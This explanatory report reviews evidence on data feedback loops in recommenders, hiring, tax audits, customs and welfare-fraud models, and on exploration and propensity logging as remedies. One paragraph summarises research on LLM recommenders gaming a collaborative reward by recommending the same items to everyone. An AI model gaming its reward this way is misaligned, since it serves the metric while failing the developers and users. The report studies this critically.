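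The effect on individuals is harder to interpret. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), by the same group, reported that the loop made each person's purchases more varied. The 2026 paper calls this gain illusory, because each person's choices became less varied over time no matter how often they followed recommendations. But the settings included users who never followed recommendations, and if their choices also became less varied, the recommender cannot be the only cause. A more likely explanation is the rule for choosing without recommendations, which draws 80% of the options from items that are already popular or that the user has chosen before. On Last.fm, people who relied more on recommendations still had more varied listening at the end of the two years.

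In both datasets, purchases and listening became more concentrated, but the increase slowed over time. This looks more like levelling off than a feedback loop that continues until only one hit is left.

Some newer recommenders use language models. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) examines "exposure collapse", a narrowing of what such a system recommends when developers tune it with a reward from an older recommender trained on past interactions. Part of the older recommender's score for an item is the same for every user, so the language model can earn a higher reward by recommending the same high-scoring items to everyone. The experiments collected no new clicks during tuning, so they concern only how a language model can exaggerate a pattern in existing records, which is one step in a data feedback loop.

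### Evidence from live platforms

Barlacchi and colleagues explain that researchers rely on simulations largely because they have little access to companies' data and can rarely observe a platform for long. The field experiments Barlacchi and colleagues review reach conflicting conclusions. Lee and Hosanagar found in 2018 that recommendations led individual shoppers to explore more but concentrated total demand. Holtz and colleagues found in a 2020 experiment on Spotify that recommendations made people's listening less diverse.

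Such experiments can measure how recommendations affect users, but, as in policing, isolating the effect of retraining would require comparing two models, one retrained on ordinary clicks and the other on clicks from randomly ordered pages. None of these field experiments, as Barlacchi and colleagues describe them, makes that comparison. A live experiment on short videos, covered in the next section, instead deliberately shows items the model is unsure about.

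### Radicalization is a separate question

Narrowing is different from pushing users towards political extremes, which people often worry recommenders do. A system could narrow its recommendations to a few harmless hits, or it could lead people to extreme videos while drawing on more and more channels.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. Some earlier researchers had followed real viewers but didn't know what those people would have watched if they had relied on recommendations alone. Others had used bots that clicked on recommendations automatically, but had no matching real viewers to compare them with.

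Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches, using real people's YouTube viewing histories. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. Another always played the top recommendation beside the current video, and the other two picked at random, one from the sidebar and one from the homepage. The researchers compared the partisanship of the person's choices with that of the videos each recommendation-following bot watched to estimate how much the person's own preferences added.

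On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and it did not change over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewing history to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebars after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

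This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not driving most users to extremes in the period studied. The researchers caution that it applies only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. They also caution that they ran the bots faster than people watch and used histories only from desktop computers.

The experiment cannot show whether retraining narrows the data. All the bots used a recommender that YouTube had already trained on people's past behaviour, and the real histories probably included many videos that YouTube had recommended. Any narrowing from earlier rounds of training could therefore have affected both sides of the comparison. The sidebar's quick adjustment is not evidence about retraining either, because a recommender can respond to a user's new history without retraining. Pagan and colleagues would call that a feature loop.

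In a side analysis closer to this question, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the popularity of the videos instead of their partisanship and found no consistent effect in either direction. This is slight evidence against the idea that YouTube steered people towards popular videos, but the analysis did not compare successive versions of the recommender.

### How much of the loop is established?

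Documenting a feedback loop requires evidence for four links. The experiments establish the first, that a system's decisions change the recorded data. Changing the order of results changed what people clicked on at both Google and Expedia.

The second link, retraining on the altered records, is common practice. Chaney and colleagues describe live recommenders as regularly retrained on data that their own recommendations have influenced. However, none of the field experiments tracks whether those records were used to train a particular platform's next model.

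Evidence for the third link, that retraining makes the narrowing worse, comes from simulations, and the clearest of them changed more than the retraining.

Expedia's random searches offer a partial test of the fourth link, measuring the error against data the model did not select. Using a model of how people search and book, Greminger estimated that several other rankings would have produced more bookings and revenue than Expedia's own and served customers better. The analysis does not establish whether Expedia's ranking did worse because it was trained on its own clicks.

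## Does choosing uncertain options on purpose repair the data, and at what cost?

Online platforms risk much less than banks when they explore, because a bad choice means a dull video rather than a bad loan. This helps explain why the largest live experiments on exploration come from platforms.

### Three ways to explore

Suppose a site has one slot to fill and three clips to choose from. Clip A has 100 clicks from 1,000 showings (10%), clip B has 2 from 25 (8%), and clip C has 50 from 1,000 (5%). If the site always shows the clip with the best record, it will keep showing A, even if 15% of visitors would click B in the long run.

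The simplest remedy is to choose at random a fixed share of the time, which engineers call epsilon-greedy. On 5% of visits, the site picks one of the three clips at random. B then gets about 17 of every 1,000 visits. C gets the same number, although the site already has plenty of evidence that C is poor.

An optimistic method called upper confidence bound (UCB) ranks each clip by the top of the plausible range for its click rate. If the top is set at 1.96 standard errors above the click rate so far, A scores 11.9%, B 18.6% and C 6.4%, so the site shows B to everyone. If B's click rate stays at 8%, its score drops below A's after about 165 more showings, and the site goes back to showing A. Random choice would need about 10,000 visits to collect as much data on B.

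With Thompson sampling, the site instead draws a random click rate from each clip's plausible range on each visit and shows the clip with the highest draw. If the ranges are bell curves, the site shows B on about 36% of visits at first and almost never shows C. B's curve narrows as the site collects data on it, so the site keeps showing B often only if people click on it.

Random choice wastes the most visits, but it produces the most useful log, because the site's operators know the propensity of every choice in advance. Under pure optimism, B's propensity is 100% and the others' is zero, so there is no overlap. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) adds that optimism depends on reliable estimates of uncertainty, and that engineers find it hard to control how much Thompson sampling explores.

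### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the existing system or the changed one. A/B tests work badly for exploration because both groups share one catalogue. If users in the exploring group discover a good new video, their clicks enter the common log, and the existing system starts recommending the video to the other group too. The other group then benefits from the discovery without having been shown the new videos that turned out to be bad.

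Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem for Google on a short-video platform with billions of users. They paired each group of users with its own group of videos, so that, for example, 5% of users saw only one 5% of the videos and another 5% of users saw only a different 5%. All of a creator's videos went to the same group. The two percentages had to match because exploration by 5% of users would barely change the whole catalogue.

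One group used the existing system. The other had slots reserved for new and little-seen videos similar to those each user had watched before. A video was no longer eligible for these slots once it had received a set number of positive interactions. Su and colleagues counted only the interactions it received after that, so the count measured how well the video did without the reserved slots.

| Positive interactions after the help ended | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos reaching this level |
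|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Over three months, exploration increased the number of successful videos by about half at every level, from modest successes to the biggest hits. This is strong evidence that the existing system had been overlooking good videos. However, the gap in early successes kept widening partly because creators in the exploring group made more videos that did well, so discovering existing videos explains only part of the increase. Total viewing is very unlikely to have risen by half, so the new successes probably took attention from other videos.

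In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a catalogue itself reduced viewing at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They ran the same recommendation policy in every group and varied only how many creators' posts each group could see. Reducing the share of creators each group could see from 70% to 10% cut viewing time on new and little-seen content by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. In Google's test, both groups had an equally thin catalogue, so most of this loss should cancel out in the comparison. But exploration might work differently when users can choose from the full catalogue.

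### From a wider catalogue to happier users

Su and colleagues indirectly tested whether users benefit from having more successful videos on the platform. They hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. Each user had a different set of hidden videos, so no video disappeared from the platform. The system also nominated extra candidates, so the ranking model still had as many videos to choose from.

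Su and colleagues measured how many people each day had at least one satisfying interaction, as predicted from satisfaction surveys. That number fell significantly, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in discoverable videos, meaning those that reach a given level of success. The researchers infer that more such videos would make users more satisfied, but warn that the benefit could level off.

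This is the weakest step in their argument, because hiding videos at random removes some established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos whose absence users had not noticed. In a similar test by Shen and colleagues at Snap, hiding 10% of the catalogue reduced viewing time by only 1.18%, with a margin of error of 0.71 points. Hiding 5% had no clear effect.

Their model explains why the loss is so small. Suppose each viewer gets the best match among the videos that remain, and exceptionally good matches are rare but not vanishingly so. If a fraction $p$ of the catalogue remains, the share of engagement lost is approximately

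$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that the best matches stand out less. Shen and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 14.9 for viewing time. Keeping 90% of the catalogue then costs about 0.7% of viewing time, because a viewer who loses the best match can usually get one nearly as good.

Su and colleagues also tested exploration on users directly. For six weeks, 0.3% of traffic used a ranking model with a form of Thompson sampling, and another 0.3% used the existing model. The existing neural network turned each pairing of a user and a video into a list of 128 numbers, $\phi$, and used it to predict whether the user would finish the video. The new system also estimated how uncertain each prediction was:

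$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2\,\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi$$

Here $\Sigma$ summarises the pairings already in the training data, and $\sigma^2$ sets how much the system explores overall. A pairing unlike past ones gets a larger variance. The system drew a random score for each video from its bell curve and ranked the videos by these scores. As intended, uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos.

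Positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users increased steadily. Such a small share of traffic could hardly have changed the data both models trained on, so these gains probably came from the videos people saw rather than from retraining.

In a separate test that split users and videos together, the same ranking model increased the number of early successes by 5% to 6%. Reserved slots had increased it by 58.5% or more, so they did far more to widen the catalogue. Su and colleagues do not report how much the slots reduced immediate engagement.

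### Did retraining on the new data improve the model?

A wider catalogue does not necessarily mean a better model. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups' models train on the same log, so Su and colleagues ran a further experiment that kept the training data separate. One part used 5% of traffic to collect two logs, one from the existing system and one from a version using Thompson sampling, and each log trained its own model. In the other part, both models served users without exploration, so they differed only in their training data.

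The model trained on exploration data led to significantly higher user satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months. This is the most direct field evidence so far that a live recommender's choices reduce the value of its own training data, because it compares retrained models rather than just users' clicks. It doesn't show a runaway loop, however, because the advantage would grow whether the ordinary model got worse or stayed the same while the other improved.

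It is also unclear whether the model's predictions became more accurate. Su and colleagues measured uncertainty by training five versions of each model and checking how much their predictions differed. The predictions differed less when the versions were trained on exploration data, but similar predictions can still be wrong. The published results include no prediction errors on a random reference sample.

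Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of exploration separately on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. They trained two models on equal amounts of data, but only one model's data included data from exploration. They divided users into four groups, so that each model ranked videos for one group that saw no exploratory videos and one for which about 6% of videos were exploratory. The table compares three of the groups with the fourth, which had the model trained without exploration data and saw no exploratory videos. A strong connection means that a user repeatedly engaged with the same creator.

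| What users got | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Model trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No clear change |
| Both | No clear change | +3.50% |

In the four-week test, better training data therefore recovered about half of the engagement lost to exploration. Connections increased much more when users got both the exploratory videos and the retrained model, perhaps because the retrained model ranked those videos better.

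The middle row matters most for a company's budget because those users got a better model without seeing any exploratory videos. A platform could therefore explore with a few users and use the results for everyone. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a Google system of this kind, which used at most 2% of traffic to try out up to about a million new videos. Using the results to recommend new videos raised daily active users by 0.04% in a test lasting several weeks.

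### Finding cheaper ways to explore

How much exploration lowers user satisfaction depends on how much of it each person sees. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked more than 600 people to pick a film from a made-up streaming service. A panel recommended five films at a time, and the researchers replaced between none and all five with random ones. According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, the researchers' own summary, one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant or helpful people found the panel. With three or more, satisfaction and clicks fell sharply. But each level of exploration had only about 100 people, too few to detect losses as small as Facebook's, and the experiment didn't test repeated use.

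Chen and Hegde looked for a place on the home page where showing random titles would reduce engagement less. They worked on a streaming service with more than 100 million monthly users, where the top rows of the page attract most viewing. They put a row of randomly chosen titles further down, at a point that about 10% of sessions reached and that accounted for about 1% of engagement. For comparison, they mixed random titles into the main row of recommendations for another group of users.

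Engagement rose by 0.28% with the separate row and fell by 0.13% with the mixed one, but neither change was statistically significant. The test therefore found no clear loss of engagement from either design and does not show that the separate row is better.

Chen and Hegde later used the random data to suggest titles on the home page, by pairing the random titles people watched with what those people had watched before. Engagement rose by 0.94%, a statistically significant increase. But the comparison group had no additional source of suggestions, so some of the increase might have come from having another source rather than from the randomness. A source built in the same way from ordinary viewing data would have been a better control. The viewers were also not a random sample, since only people who scrolled far enough could see the random titles.

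Other work tries to waste fewer showings. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a live test in which new options joined a running comparison. Using existing knowledge instead of starting from scratch cut the share of showings spent on losing options from 64.1% to 50.6%. Exploration can still be too slow for a catalogue that changes quickly. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), a study of YouTube Music, notes that simpler predictions often do as well for new releases.

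A test on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, seems to be evidence against random exploration. Fan, Meng and colleagues (*From Waste to Discovery*, 2026) added random videos from categories that users had not seen recently. This had no significant effect on how many new categories users encountered or how much they watched. The researchers attribute this to the ranking model, which overestimated clicks by 14.7% for unfamiliar categories but only 4.2% for familiar ones.

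They had more success with videos that the model had scored highly in the previous 30 days but that had never been shown to the user. Adding these raised the number of new categories by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%.

Neither result shows whether exploration repairs the data. Taobao divided only its users, so its tests would have missed the benefits that Google found by splitting the catalogue. Reusing high-scoring videos also provides almost no data on videos that the model wrongly scores low, so that gap would remain. If anything, the model's overestimates are a reason to explore unfamiliar categories, because the results could correct them.

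### Exploration in hiring

Employers don't learn how applicants they never interview would have done, just as lenders don't learn whether applicants they reject would have repaid. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large US company between 2016 and 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

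The researchers compared two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. The standard one picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring one used optimism and added a bonus for unusual applicants:

$$\text{score} = \hat{P}(\text{hired} \mid X) + 1.96\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})^\top V^{-1}(X-\bar{X})}$$

$X$ stands for the applicant's characteristics, $\bar{X}$ for the average applicant's, and $V$ for how much these characteristics vary in the training data. An applicant with a rare background gets a larger bonus, which shrinks as the company interviews more people like them.

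| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm would have selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and a larger share of its interviewees would have been hired. It appears to do slightly worse than the standard algorithm, as one would expect if exploration worsens results in the short term.

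But Li and colleagues tested both algorithms by replaying past applications, so they knew the outcome only when a recruiter had interviewed the person. If the exploring algorithm picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, only those five could enter its training data. It would learn more slowly than in live use and keep exploring for longer. If the five were also better than their résumés suggested, it would become too optimistic about theatre graduates in general.

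The hiring rates for the algorithms are therefore estimates, based on similar applicants whom the company did interview. They would be too high if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons missing from the data. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had little useful information beyond the data.

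The study provides much more evidence about whom exploration would select than about whether it repairs the data. Li and colleagues found no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months of real applications. They found learning only in simulations. When they gradually raised the quality of Black applicants, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the other one. In simulations where quality fell, it selected far fewer minority applicants, so exploration does not guarantee lasting diversity.

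Exploration also does not correct any bias in the outcome itself. The algorithms learned from the company's hiring decisions, so if interviewers undervalue some applicants, interviewing more of them will only record that judgement more often.

### When the uncertain option is a person

A viewer who gets a dull video loses a few seconds and may get better recommendations later. In hiring, an exploratory interview takes up employees' time and gives the applicant a chance at a job. But the number of interviews is limited, so someone with a higher predicted chance of success may miss out on one because their background is more common. What the company learns mainly benefits later applicants.

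The choice of whom to explore can also raise legal questions. In Li and colleagues' model, race, ethnicity and gender affected both the predictions and the exploration bonuses, and US regulators look for employers who treat applicants differently on those grounds. When Li and colleagues removed these variables, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than the share among applicants the recruiters chose. The estimated hiring rate fell slightly.

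Exploration can also harm the person selected, as when a borrower approved at random falls behind on the loan. A taxpayer audited at random bears the burden of an inspection with no prospect of a benefit such as a loan or a job.

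## Do random inspections correct models that choose whom to inspect?

Tax offices, customs services, insurers and welfare agencies can investigate only a small share of their cases, and many use a model to decide which. Their records resemble patrol data, because these organizations find fraud only where they look. A model that learns from past investigations therefore partly learns what earlier investigators suspected.

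These records are worse than police records in one respect, because a false tax return has no obvious victim to report it. But auditors also record the inspections that find nothing, so the agency knows how often its inspections find fraud, a rate that the urn model of policing left out. The main danger is a persistent gap in the data, like the lender's, for types of fraud that the model wrongly rates as unlikely.

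Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Their results suggest that such an insurer can fail to learn which characteristics indicate fraud, even after many investigations. They propose choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. A claim rated at 20% is then ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2%, but either can be chosen. In their simulations, an insurer using this method learned the correct pattern.

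They also prove that the insurer can update its model with the standard formula, as if it had picked claims at random, provided its choices depend only on what it has already recorded. So when learning fails, the cause is the insurer's choice of claims rather than the formula.

### A tax score trained on random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept its main audit score out of this loop by training it on random audits. Each year, its National Research Program selects about 15,000 tax returns at random, with different odds for different income and tax-credit groups, and examiners check them almost line by line. The sample is roughly one return in 10,000, and about 2% of the returns audited for 2014.

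The IRS weights the results of its random audits to represent all taxpayers and uses them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It also uses them to train the Discriminant Function, a score that helps select ordinary audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the results of ordinary audits do not go into the training data, so the audits the score helps select don't affect its next version.

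This separation costs money, because a random audit usually finds less unpaid tax than a targeted one. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They ran simulations that treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. In each simulated year, an algorithm could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns and had to estimate the average underpayment across all the returns.

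| How the algorithm chose audits | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average underpayment | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from random audits only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
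| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing 10% of audits at random reduced the bias by more than half. Revenue was about 5% lower, but that difference was within the margin of error. The 60 random audits a year were too few to give a reliable estimate by themselves, and the estimate varied widely from run to run. It is unbiased in theory, and the 4.3% in the table comes from the small sample.

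Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' method, resembles the insurance proposal. It groups returns by predicted underpayment, selects more heavily from the high-risk groups, and picks at random within each group. Because each return's odds of selection are known, the method can correct for them afterwards. The estimate has almost no bias but varies more than the model's estimate. US budget rules have called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments, so the IRS may prefer a noisy estimate to one that is consistently wrong.

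Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most money, which seems to count against exploration. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns varied its choices enough for it to keep learning. But the model could audit roughly one return in 20, whereas the IRS audits about one in 200, and they warn that this accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population. They also found that adding non-random audits to the training data improved predictions, so an agency that trains only on random audits loses some useful information.

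### Auditing the auditors

Researchers have also used the random audits to examine how the IRS chooses whom to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They give a range because the IRS doesn't record race, and they had to estimate it from names and neighbourhoods.

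Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Ordinary audits reveal underpayment only on the returns the IRS chose to inspect, so they could not show whether Black claimants underpaid more than others. The researchers therefore pooled 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, took the returns that claimed the credit, and simulated different ways of selecting 1.45% of them, the IRS's audit rate for this group.

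| Returns selected | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The second row is the most informative about feedback because its model was trained only on random audits, with no feedback loop. That model came close to reproducing the actual disparity when its goal was to find overclaimed credits, but the disparity reversed when the goal was to find all unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues explain that the largest underpayments came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Errors about which children a taxpayer could claim, which inflate credits, were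 more common among Black taxpayers.

Random inspections can therefore correct which cases enter the data, but not a poor choice of what to predict. Changing what the model predicts here would also add about $310 to the cost of the average audit. The share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and those audits cost about $370 each, compared with $23 for other returns that claim the credit. The average amount found would rise by much more, from $5,952 to $10,164, but the IRS might not have enough trained examiners to do as many audits.

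The IRS commissioner at the time, Daniel Werfel, confirmed the findings and promised changes, according to the US policy organisation CSSP.

Random selection also does not correct for what inspectors miss. Even the line-by-line audits miss some tax evasion, especially among people with the highest incomes. Auditing more of those people at random would not reveal income that examiners cannot find.

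### Customs models that inspect only what they suspect

Customs records show what happens when a model keeps retraining on its own choices for years, which the IRS evidence does not. Several African countries used to inspect nearly all their imports, so researchers can replay those records, hide from the model the results of inspections it would not have ordered, and still know what it missed.

In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (first released as *Take a Chance*), Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) simulated customs inspections for three countries they call M, N and T. The simulated customs office began by inspecting everything, then reduced inspections to 10% of imports, and retrained its model every week. In one version, the office inspected only the most suspicious items. In another, it chose a tenth of its inspections at random.

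In country T, the suspicion-only version recovered 15.6% of the revenue that perfect targeting would have recovered, and the version with random inspections recovered 56.7%. Trade had changed, with new countries supplying some of the goods, and the suspicion-only version had no way to learn about these changes. In countries M and N, random inspections also helped, but by less than two percentage points.

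For country T, the researchers also compared inspecting on suspicion alone with a version that made 10% of its inspections exploratory. Each strategy would have inspected 410,949 items. The reported fraud rates imply that suspicion alone would have found about 48,000 frauds, and the version with exploration about 115,000. About 94% of the exploratory inspections found nothing wrong, but they improved the model's other choices enough that officers would have opened about 66,000 fewer honest shipments overall.

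For example, one importer made 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated office inspected none. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud. After the model retrained on it, the office caught larger frauds by the same importer, which it would never have caught if it had inspected only declarations the model found suspicious from the start.

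In *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2021), Mai, Hoang and colleagues added a fourth country, C, and varied the share of inspections chosen at random from none to all. The best share was 10% in country T and 20% in country C, but zero in M and N, where trade patterns were more stable. In country C, inspecting only suspicious items worked best until 2018 and then fell behind. A customs office could not have known the best share in advance.

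They therefore tested a method that adjusts the random share according to how much imports have changed and how well recent inspections have worked.

| Country | Revenue recovered by suspicion alone | Revenue recovered with an adjustable random share |
|---|---|---|
| T | 14.1% | 43.9% |
| C | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| N | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| M | 61.9% | 56.2% |

The percentages are shares of the revenue that perfect targeting would have recovered. Random inspections modestly reduced the revenue recovered in the two stable countries but prevented a collapse in country T. In the last six months there, choosing inspections only by the model's predictions found slightly less fraud than choosing them entirely at random.

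This evidence is unusually complete because it compares two series of retrained models on real cases and measures both against nearly full inspection. It shows a persistent gap that becomes more harmful as trade changes. But three of the four countries appear in both papers, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation. The papers' results for M and N also differ slightly, perhaps because they used different models and, in country M, different inspection rates.

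Both papers describe replays of fixed records, so importers could not react to the inspections. In a live system, fraudsters might move to goods that the model ignores, which would make random checks more valuable. Inspections might also deter fraud, which a replay cannot show. Kim and colleagues piloted an earlier model in live use and say that changes in trade could ruin its performance, but they give no figures from the pilot.

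### Where welfare-fraud models got their labels

Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

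Some of those investigations came from a random sample, and others from anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Rotterdam retrained the model every year on data that also included cases the model had selected, so the deployed model was in a feedback loop. Nobody has published a comparison of successive models that would show whether the loop increased their errors.

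The city had a random comparison group, which showed how unrepresentative the training data were. About 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken a rule, some of them unintentionally, compared with about half of the people in the training data. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other characteristic, and younger people got higher scores.

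Rotterdam trained its model on random cases mixed in with all the others. It could have kept the random cases separate, as the IRS does, or given them more weight. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 50% more violations per investigation, about two-thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

Amsterdam took more care over fairness with its model, Smart Check, but also trained it on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found in a separate investigation that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. The model flagged anyone above a fixed score, so training it on such a high share of suspicious cases may have led it to flag too many people. Rotterdam avoided this problem by investigating only the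 highest-ranked recipients.

In an early test, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, which largely removed this difference. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The model also increased the number of investigations, and those it prompted were barely more likely to find a problem than those prompted by caseworkers.

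The city shelved the model that November. The model had screened every application during the pilot, so there was no comparison group to show how caseworkers would have handled them. The pilot is evidence of a poor training sample but not of a feedback loop, because the city dropped the model before retraining it on the pilot's results.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. That answer does not show how the agency labelled its training cases or whether it kept a random comparison group.

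### What a random inspection costs

Suppose an agency makes $n$ inspections and gives a share $s$ of them to chance. If the model's picks turn up fraud at rate $h$, and the rate among all cases is $b$, the agency immediately gives up about

$$n\,s\,(h-b)$$

cases of fraud. This probably overstates the loss, because an agency would replace the model's least suspicious picks first.

Rotterdam carried out roughly 1,000 investigations a year. If the model's picks turned up violations at 1.5 times the random rate of 21%, choosing 10% of cases at random would have found about ten fewer violations a year and put about ten more innocent people under investigation. Random selection loses less when the model is weaker, and in the last months of the country T replay it lost nothing. The IRS gives up more for each random audit, since targeted audits in the IRS replay found over three times as much money.

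A random share of only 2% is enough for the IRS because it does so many audits. A random sample's precision depends mainly on its size, and 15,000 cases are enough to estimate a violation rate of 21% to within one percentage point. With Rotterdam's 100 cases, the margin would be about eight points, and the city would have to pool several years of cases to narrow it.

The burden of inspections depends on how intrusive they are as well as how many innocent people are inspected. A customs inspection may delay a shipment, but a welfare investigation in Rotterdam could involve officials searching someone's home. Rotterdam investigated thousands of people because of high scores, and hundreds lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. Most ordinary IRS audits are letters about a few items, so taxpayers chosen at random often face a more thorough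 examination than those the agency suspects.

In Amsterdam's early test, experts re-examined old applications that the model had flagged, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants. An agency could collect some of the missing data by doing the same with a random selection of files. This would miss fraud that only a bank statement or a home visit could reveal, but it would show how often the model fails to flag problems visible in the file.

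## Can logged probabilities correct the data afterwards?

Exploration produces some data on options a system would otherwise not choose, but most of the log still covers the options it rates highest. Counterfactual logging records the probability, or propensity, of each choice. An analyst can use these probabilities to correct the imbalance and to test other decision rules, including rules devised later.

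### What to record at the moment of decision

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that stores the facts it had about each case, the action it took, the propensity (the probability of choosing that action), and the result. It saves the first three immediately and uses an ID to attach the result when it arrives.

Calculating propensities later is unreliable because the model and its inputs change. On Microsoft's news site, MSN, a new model went live every five minutes, and separate processes updated readers' browsing histories. Editors also sometimes locked an article in place, so a log that recorded only what appeared on the page would pair the editors' article with the probability of the article the model had chosen.

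To see how much such errors matter, Agarwal and colleagues damaged a day of MSN data. They trained a model on 80% of the day's records and compared its estimated performance on those records with its estimated performance on the remaining 20%, which were undamaged. With correct data, the two estimates were within 5% of each other.

| Error in the training records | Factor by which the two estimates differed |
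|---|---|
| 20% of browsing histories replaced with default values | 1.2 |
| Clicks on two popular articles arrive before the rest | 1.3 |
| Readers' demographic data missing | 2.4 |
| 10% of choices overridden, with the old probabilities kept | 3.0 |
| A marker of the chosen article included among the facts | 8.7 |

### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

Suppose a site randomly shows clip A on 90% of visits and clip B on 10%. After 1,000 visits, A has 90 clicks from 900 showings and B has 15 from 100, so A has six times as many clicks. Dividing each clip's clicks by its propensity (its probability of being shown) gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 15/0.1 = 150 for B. These figures estimate how many clicks each clip would have received if the site had shown it on all 1,000 visits, so the corrected click rates are 10% and 15%.

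Here, dividing clicks by showings gives the same answer. The weights matter when the propensity depends on the visitor, for example if the site shows A to 90% of subscribers but only 10% of newcomers, and subscribers click more on everything.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subscribers | 180 clicks from 900 showings | 24 clicks from 100 showings |
| 1,000 newcomers | 4 clicks from 100 showings | 54 clicks from 900 showings |
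| Clicks per showing | 18.4% | 7.8% |
| Click rate after weighting | 12% | 15% |

B does better with both groups, but A looks more than twice as good because the site mostly showed A to people who click a lot. A's weighted click rate is (180/0.9 + 4/0.1)/2,000, or 12%.

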